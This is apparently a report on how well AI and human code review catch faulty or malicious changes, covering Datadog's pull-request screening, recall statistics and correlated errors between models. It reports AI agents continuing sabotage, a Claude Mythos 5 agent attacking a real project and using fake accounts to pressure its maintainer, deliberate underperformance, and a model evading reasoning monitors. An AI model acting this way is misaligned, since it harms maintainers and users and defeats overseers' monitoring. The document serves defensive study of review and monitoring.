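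Sabotage by models appears to be rare under normal conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested four Claude models doing AI research and found no case in which a model started sabotaging the work unprompted. When AISI placed the models partway through work that was already undermining the research, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none. These figures measure how often the models misbehaved, not how often a reviewer noticed, but they matter for review because the rarer sabotage is, the larger the share of a reviewer's warnings that will be false alarms.

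### Screening pull requests for malicious code

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, has published the most detailed results on pull requests. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes a system that reads the diff of every pull request at the company, along with details such as the author and the type of project. The system labels each pull request benign or malicious and explains any malicious label.

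The researchers tested it on several hundred pull requests they collected and labelled by hand. Some came from real attacks, some were attacks simulated by people or models, and the rest were ordinary work. The researchers report an accuracy above 99.3%, a balanced accuracy above 93.5% and a false alarm rate of 0.03%.

The 99.3% is the least informative of these figures. Most of the pull requests were harmless, so a system that approved everything would also have scored well. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two groups equal weight:

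balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false alarm rate) ÷ 2

A balanced accuracy of 93.5% means that recall was at least 2 × 93.5% − 100% = 87%, because the false alarm rate can't be below zero. Up to about one malicious pull request in eight may have got through. If the published thresholds are close to the true values, only about 5% of the test set was malicious, or about 25 cases in a set of 500, and the 87% would depend on three or four misses.

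The 0.03% false alarm rate must come from a larger collection, because a single false alarm among several hundred pull requests would already exceed it. It probably reflects the months in which Datadog ran the system on its own code and had its security staff check every alarm. Either way, it is a large improvement on the first prototype, whose rate was above 10%. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so the prototype would raise about 1,000 false alarms a week, compared with 3 at the later rate. If one pull request a week were malicious and the system had 87% recall, a security team would get about four alarms a week, which it could easily check, and roughly one in four or five would be real.

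Datadog's 87% recall on malicious changes is higher than Opus 5's 71.9% on accidental bugs, which fits the idea that harmful code can stand out. The comparison is loose because Datadog's system only has to recognise that a change is malicious, while a reviewer in CRBugBench has to describe a particular bug. Datadog also chose the attacks, measured its own system and sells it to customers. The system detected every malicious commit linked to the known package compromises in Datadog's collection, but known attacks may be easier to detect than undiscovered ones.

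Datadog's own attack specialists tried to fool the system, and the company used their attempts to improve it. Lamb and colleagues don't report how many of those attempts succeeded, which would be the best evidence of how well the system stops someone determined to get a harmful change past it.

They found that the system's judgements got worse on very large diffs, so they divided each large diff into pieces and treated the whole pull request as malicious if any piece looked malicious. This helps the model find harmful code that is recognisable on its own, but not harm that depends on changes in different pieces.

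### What a second stage adds

Datadog later added a second stage, described in *From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues). A cheap model first checks whether anything in a change looks suspicious. If so, a stronger model investigates and can open files, read the project's history and look into the author's account. The table shows the results on 690 test diffs. Its last two rows are calculated from the accuracy and the number of false alarms.

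| Result on 690 test diffs | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 99.86% |
| False alarms | 17 | 0 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | about 18 | about 1 |
| Malicious diffs missed | about 1 | about 1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from removing false alarms. This is a consequence of the design. The second model never sees a change that the first one cleared, so it can overrule a false alarm but can't rescue a miss. It can also add misses of its own by clearing a malicious change that the first model had flagged:

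recall of both stages = recall of the first × recall of the second on what it receives

Doutre and colleagues don't say how many of the 690 diffs were malicious, so the single miss can't be converted into a recall rate. Recall would be 99% if 100 of the diffs were malicious, and 90% if 10 were.

Because the first stage limits recall, Datadog made it flag changes more readily. After the model mistook some imitations of Datadog's web addresses for real ones, Datadog also added a conventional program that checks addresses against a fixed list.

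The company now applies the system to whole third-party software packages, where it detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious ones. Some of the failures in its experiments occurred because packages were too large for the second model to process. Giving that model an outline of the package and letting it choose which files to open removed those errors. It also raised an overall score, which combines correct verdicts with technical failures, from 94.1% to 95.2%.

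The system is cheap and fast enough for routine use. Doutre and colleagues estimate that checking a median-sized package costs about 2.5 cents, and in May 2026 the system detected a compromised version of the `node-ipc` package within five minutes. But they describe it as "not foolproof". At a detection rate of 95.5%, it misses 45 of every 1,000 malicious packages, and its detection rate for attacks unlike those in the collection is unknown.

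### The malicious pull request of July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a test of its hacking skills. AISI had given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block harmful hacking. Nobody had told the agent to attack a real project, but it did so to try to complete its task. It also created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

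AISI credits the maintainer with catching and refusing the code, and mentions a member of the public who examined it in an isolated environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) gives a fuller account, based partly on reporting by Reuters. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. Two accounts run by the agent then argued with him in the discussion, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in isolation, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malware. The maintainer closed the pull request. While investigating, Demir also found that the agent had tried to attack another project by the same developer.

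An AI model therefore helped to identify the malicious code, but only after a person had become suspicious and asked for its opinion. That is easier than picking out one bad pull request among thousands of sound ones. Demir's experience also suggests that running the code can be useful for more than finding bugs, because it gave him evidence that didn't depend on what anyone in the discussion claimed.

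AISI discovered the activity separately, through general security monitoring rather than code review. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They then searched the records of all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The security monitoring had picked up the traffic after the fact, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

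AISI doesn't mention any AI reviewer on the project, so the incident doesn't show whether one would have caught the code. No published test appears to have given AI reviewers the same pull request. AISI published a follow-up in October, but it examined why the model had attacked.

One success is also weak evidence of how often human review works. The public usually learns of an attack because somebody noticed it, so a list of known attacks will make reviewers look better than they are. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people's vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

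### Deliberately weak work

An author can also do harm by working badly on purpose. In *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (2025), researchers gave AI agents realistic machine learning tasks and found that the agents could deliberately perform at a chosen level below their real ability. Language models acting as monitors could detect sabotaged code but were worse at detecting this deliberately weak work. Combining the judgements of several monitors worked well, but the researchers warn that monitoring may still not be reliable enough to protect against sabotage.

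OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this. The company links the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and says that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. It found that the gap had grown during training but did not find the exact cause.

Reading an agent's reasoning as well as its code might reveal more harmful changes. However, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model could evade monitors of its written reasoning when testers told it to, although it was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

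## What catching every change would require

Most of the results so far give the share of changes or faults that a reviewer catches. But a team that wants a reviewer to catch every change needs to know the chance that a review misses nothing, which falls quickly as the edit grows.

### From one change to a hundred

Suppose an edit contains *n* changes and the reviewer catches each one with probability *r*, regardless of how it does on the others. Then:

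P(no misses) = *r*ⁿ

With 99% recall, a reviewer would get through 100 changes without a miss only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

| Recall on each change | No misses in 10 changes | No misses in 100 | No misses in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

For a 95% chance of catching all 100 changes, a reviewer needs a recall of about 99.95% (0.95 to the power of 1/100), or about one miss in 2,000 changes.

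*n* depends on the task. If the reviewer has to account for everything an edit altered, *n* is the number of changes, which can be in the hundreds. If it only has to find the faults, *n* is the number of faults, which is usually much smaller. Even with three faults, though, the reviewer needs a recall of 98.3% to have a 95% chance of finding them all. At the 71.9% recall that Claude Opus 5 reached on CRBugBench, the chance of finding all three would be 37%.

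### Misses tend to cluster

The formula assumes that misses are independent, but the data from *Beyond Single Bugs* suggest that they aren't. On C files with nine planted faults, Qwen2.5-72B had a recall of 38.6%. If it had caught each fault independently at that rate, it would have found all nine in 0.02% of files (0.386⁹), but it found all nine in 5.2%. For Llama 3.3 70B on Python files, the predicted rate was 0.9% and the observed rate was 18.9%.

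One explanation is that some files are much easier than others. If Qwen found everything in 5.2% of the files, its recall in the rest must have averaged about 35% to give 38.6% overall. But if the scoring ignored wrong answers, a model that named nearly every type of weakness would also have got credit for finding everything, which would exaggerate the difference between files.

Because misses can cluster, recall alone doesn't determine how often a review is complete. A reviewer with 99% recall on edits of 100 changes might miss exactly one change in every edit and never complete a review, or it might miss everything in one edit out of 100 and nothing in the other 99. Meeting the 99.95% target keeps the chance of an incomplete review to at most 5% however the misses cluster, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the chances of missing each change, which is 100 × 0.05% = 5%.

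Clustering is also a reason to review an edit again from the start after finding one miss, since there may well be others.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer helps only with what the first one missed:

share missed by both = miss rate of the first × miss rate of the second on what the first missed

People often estimate the share of bugs that two reviewers will both miss by multiplying their miss rates, which is correct only if their misses are unrelated. On CRBugBench, human reviewers score 50% by construction, because half of its bugs are ones that people caught before merging. Opus 5 catches 71.9%, so the two together would catch 86% (1 − 0.5 × 0.281) if their misses were unrelated.

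Yang and colleagues report that people and an AI agent together caught 82.1% of bugs. People caught half, and the agent caught 64.2% of the bugs they missed (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821), compared with 79.6% of the bugs they caught. At these rates, about 179 of every 1,000 bugs would escape both, compared with 140 if the agent's misses were unrelated to people's.

People and agents together are still much better than either alone, partly because they have different strengths. People did relatively better on bugs that make code hard to maintain, while agents did relatively better on severe bugs and bugs that make software unreliable.

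However, the 82.1% is a calculation, because nobody tested people and agents reviewing the same edits together. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which reviews written by a language model led expert developers to find more minor issues but no additional serious ones. A person who reads the AI's comments first may focus on the same parts of the code the AI did, and the pair could then catch less than 82.1%.

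### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Running the same model again is the easiest way to get a second review. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this on 110 faulty Python functions that had passed their visible tests. One reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of them. Eight readings caught 30.0%, counting a function as caught if any reading flagged it. If the eight readings had been independent, they would have caught about 60% (1 − 0.893⁸).

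Adding other models increased both detections and false alarms. Twenty readings by three model families caught 48.2% of the 110 faulty functions but flagged 36.0% of the sound ones. Forty readings by six families still missed 32 of the faulty functions.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared two reviews by the same model with one review each by two different models. The reviewers checked 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. In a fresh session, Claude caught 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 caught 64. Together they caught 85, compared with 64 for two Claude reviews. If the two models' catches had been independent, the expected total would have been 96. Adding GPT-5.4 therefore helped more than repeating Claude's review, but GPT-5.4 may simply have been the stronger reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews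 caught almost as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference could be chance.

A different reviewer can also do harm. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming contest problems and then review each other's solutions and their own. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final version. These counts follow from the published comparisons:

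| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty solutions repaired | Sound solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |

Claude repaired few of its own faulty solutions, and GPT-5.5 repaired no more of them. This may be because those ten problems were hard, rather than because Claude has trouble spotting its own mistakes. A team that picks a reviewer only because it comes from another company could end up with worse code.

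Stronger evidence of a blind spot comes from other kinds of task. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that models better at solving problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family. Checking helped most when it was done by a model from a different family.

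But models from different companies share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. If that holds for code review, a second excellent reviewer may catch fewer of the changes the first one missed than its own score suggests.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gives direct evidence that AI agents share mistakes when writing code. It repeats a 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately made many of the same errors. AI agents from several companies wrote 48 versions of a missile-launch program in three programming languages. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many versions drew a circle through three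 points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which isn't always the same circle. A reviewer that would make this mistake itself seems likely to accept it in someone else's code.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 problems with twelve models. A majority vote among five programs gave 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when all five programs came from one model. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, which are also easy for a reviewer to overlook.

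Evidence from code review is mixed on whether different models find different problems. Kumar and colleagues found that their five reviewers largely caught the same bugs, and that all five found nothing in 19 of 150 samples. On AACR-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that only 11 of the valid comments came from three models, while many came from just one. The two results are compatible if models differ most in which minor points they raise. In CRBugBench, which counts only bugs, combining reviews from three different models worked no better than combining three reviews by one model.

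How a team combines the reviews also affects how many bugs it catches. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote among code reviewers would likewise discard a bug that only one of them found. To raise recall, a team has to keep every reviewer's findings and accept the extra false alarms.

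### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a vendor says that its reviewer misses at most one change in 1,000. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a miss rate of 0.1%, the vendor needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. To support the 0.05% required for an edit with 100 changes, it needs about 6,000. A single miss raises the 3,000 to roughly 4,700.

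No benchmark described so far could support such a claim about bugs. A perfect score on CRBugBench's 1,000 public tasks would only show that the miss rate was probably below 0.3%. The answer key is also too inaccurate, since about one task in 13 is flawed. Testing whether a model notices every change is much easier, because a program can make thousands of edits and record exactly what it altered.

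The experiment by Ron and colleagues shows that a smaller test can miss faults. All 48 programs had passed 200 random tests, so failure rates of up to 1.5% were still plausible. On the million inputs, 21 of the programs failed at least once, and the worst failed on 1.05% of inputs. A program with that failure rate has about a one in eight chance of passing 200 random tests.

These tests are also weaker when misses cluster in the same edits. Suppose a company tests its reviewer on 300 edits with ten changes each. If the reviewer always catches either all ten or none, the company has run 300 independent trials, not 3,000, and a test with no misses supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1%.

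### Changes unlike those in the test

The bound applies only to changes drawn from the same mixture as the test. Suppose configuration edits make up 2% of a company's changes but none of its test set, and the reviewer misses half of them. Its overall miss rate is then at least 1%, ten times the apparent limit from 3,000 clean trials. More trials without configuration edits wouldn't reveal this. An author who deliberately makes the kinds of changes the reviewer tends to miss creates a similar problem.

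The lower recall on private code in CRBugBench is a milder version of this. The same reviewer can also have a different miss rate on the same code if its instructions change. When Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, it flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10. In a separate test on scientific code, rewording the task to focus on a single step lowered recall from 87.7% to 72.8% and the share of correct programs flagged from 68.7% to 36.0%. A team that changes its model or prompt therefore can't reuse the old bound and has to start counting again.

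### Which checks guarantee coverage

Some of the usual remedies guarantee something specific, while others only improve the odds.

| Check | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller edits | Nothing by itself | Every fault, though recall may rise |
| A recorded verdict on each hunk | The reviewer answered for every hunk | Whether the answers are right |
| Tests | The tested behaviour on the inputs that ran | Other behaviour and inputs |
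| Formal proof | A stated property for every input the proof covers | Properties nobody stated, and false assumptions |
| Human review | Nothing by itself | Every fault, though recall may rise |

Splitting an edit of 100 changes into ten edits of ten doesn't make a miss less likely if the reviewer still has a 99% chance of catching each change, because (0.99¹⁰)¹⁰ = 0.99¹⁰⁰. Splitting helps only if the reviewer catches a larger share of the changes in small edits. The results on diff size suggest that it might, but the team still has to check how the pieces work together.

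To get a recorded verdict on each hunk, a conventional program numbers the hunks and asks the reviewer to judge each one and quote the lines that support its judgement. The program rejects the review if a verdict is missing or a quotation doesn't match the diff. The reviewer then can't skip a hunk unnoticed, but it could still misjudge one, for example by writing "shorter timeout, no problem" beside the shop's third hunk. Verdicts on individual hunks also don't cover missing code, which has no hunk, and the program has to ask separately about conflicts between hunks.

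CRBugBench gives a rough idea of how much a required verdict could help with bugs. In a little under half of the reviews that missed the bug, the agent had reported nothing about the faulty file, and the requirement would at least have made it report something. In the rest, it had commented on the file without finding the bug.

Dong tested a similar division of labour on research reports. A conventional program checked that every number in a report matched its source. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own data and none of the 25 whose numbers were wrong in the same way throughout. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25. A program can do one kind of check completely, but a team still needs a reviewer to catch errors that are consistent with the record.

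A formal proof is the strongest of these checks because it covers every input, including ones nobody thought to test. If the shop required a proof that `charge` never sends a zero or negative amount to the bank, the agent's edit would fail even if no reviewer noticed the deleted lines. For an edit that is only supposed to reorganise code, a proof that the old and new versions always behave the same way would cover the behaviour of every changed line. Proving that customers never pay twice is harder because it requires an assumption about how the bank treats repeated requests.

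Someone also has to state the right property to prove. In Dong's study, three model families all missed the same 57 faulty functions, and two AI raters judged that 44 of these involved behaviour the written specification didn't settle. A proof based on the same specification wouldn't settle whether that behaviour was correct either.

Human review doesn't improve recall if people read only the edits that the AI flagged, so they also need to read some that it cleared. If a careful reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen cleared edits and finds no faults, the reviewer can be 95% confident, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, that fewer than about 1% of cleared edits have a fault they would notice. At a company that merges 10,000 cleared edits a month, that could still mean up to 100 faulty ones.
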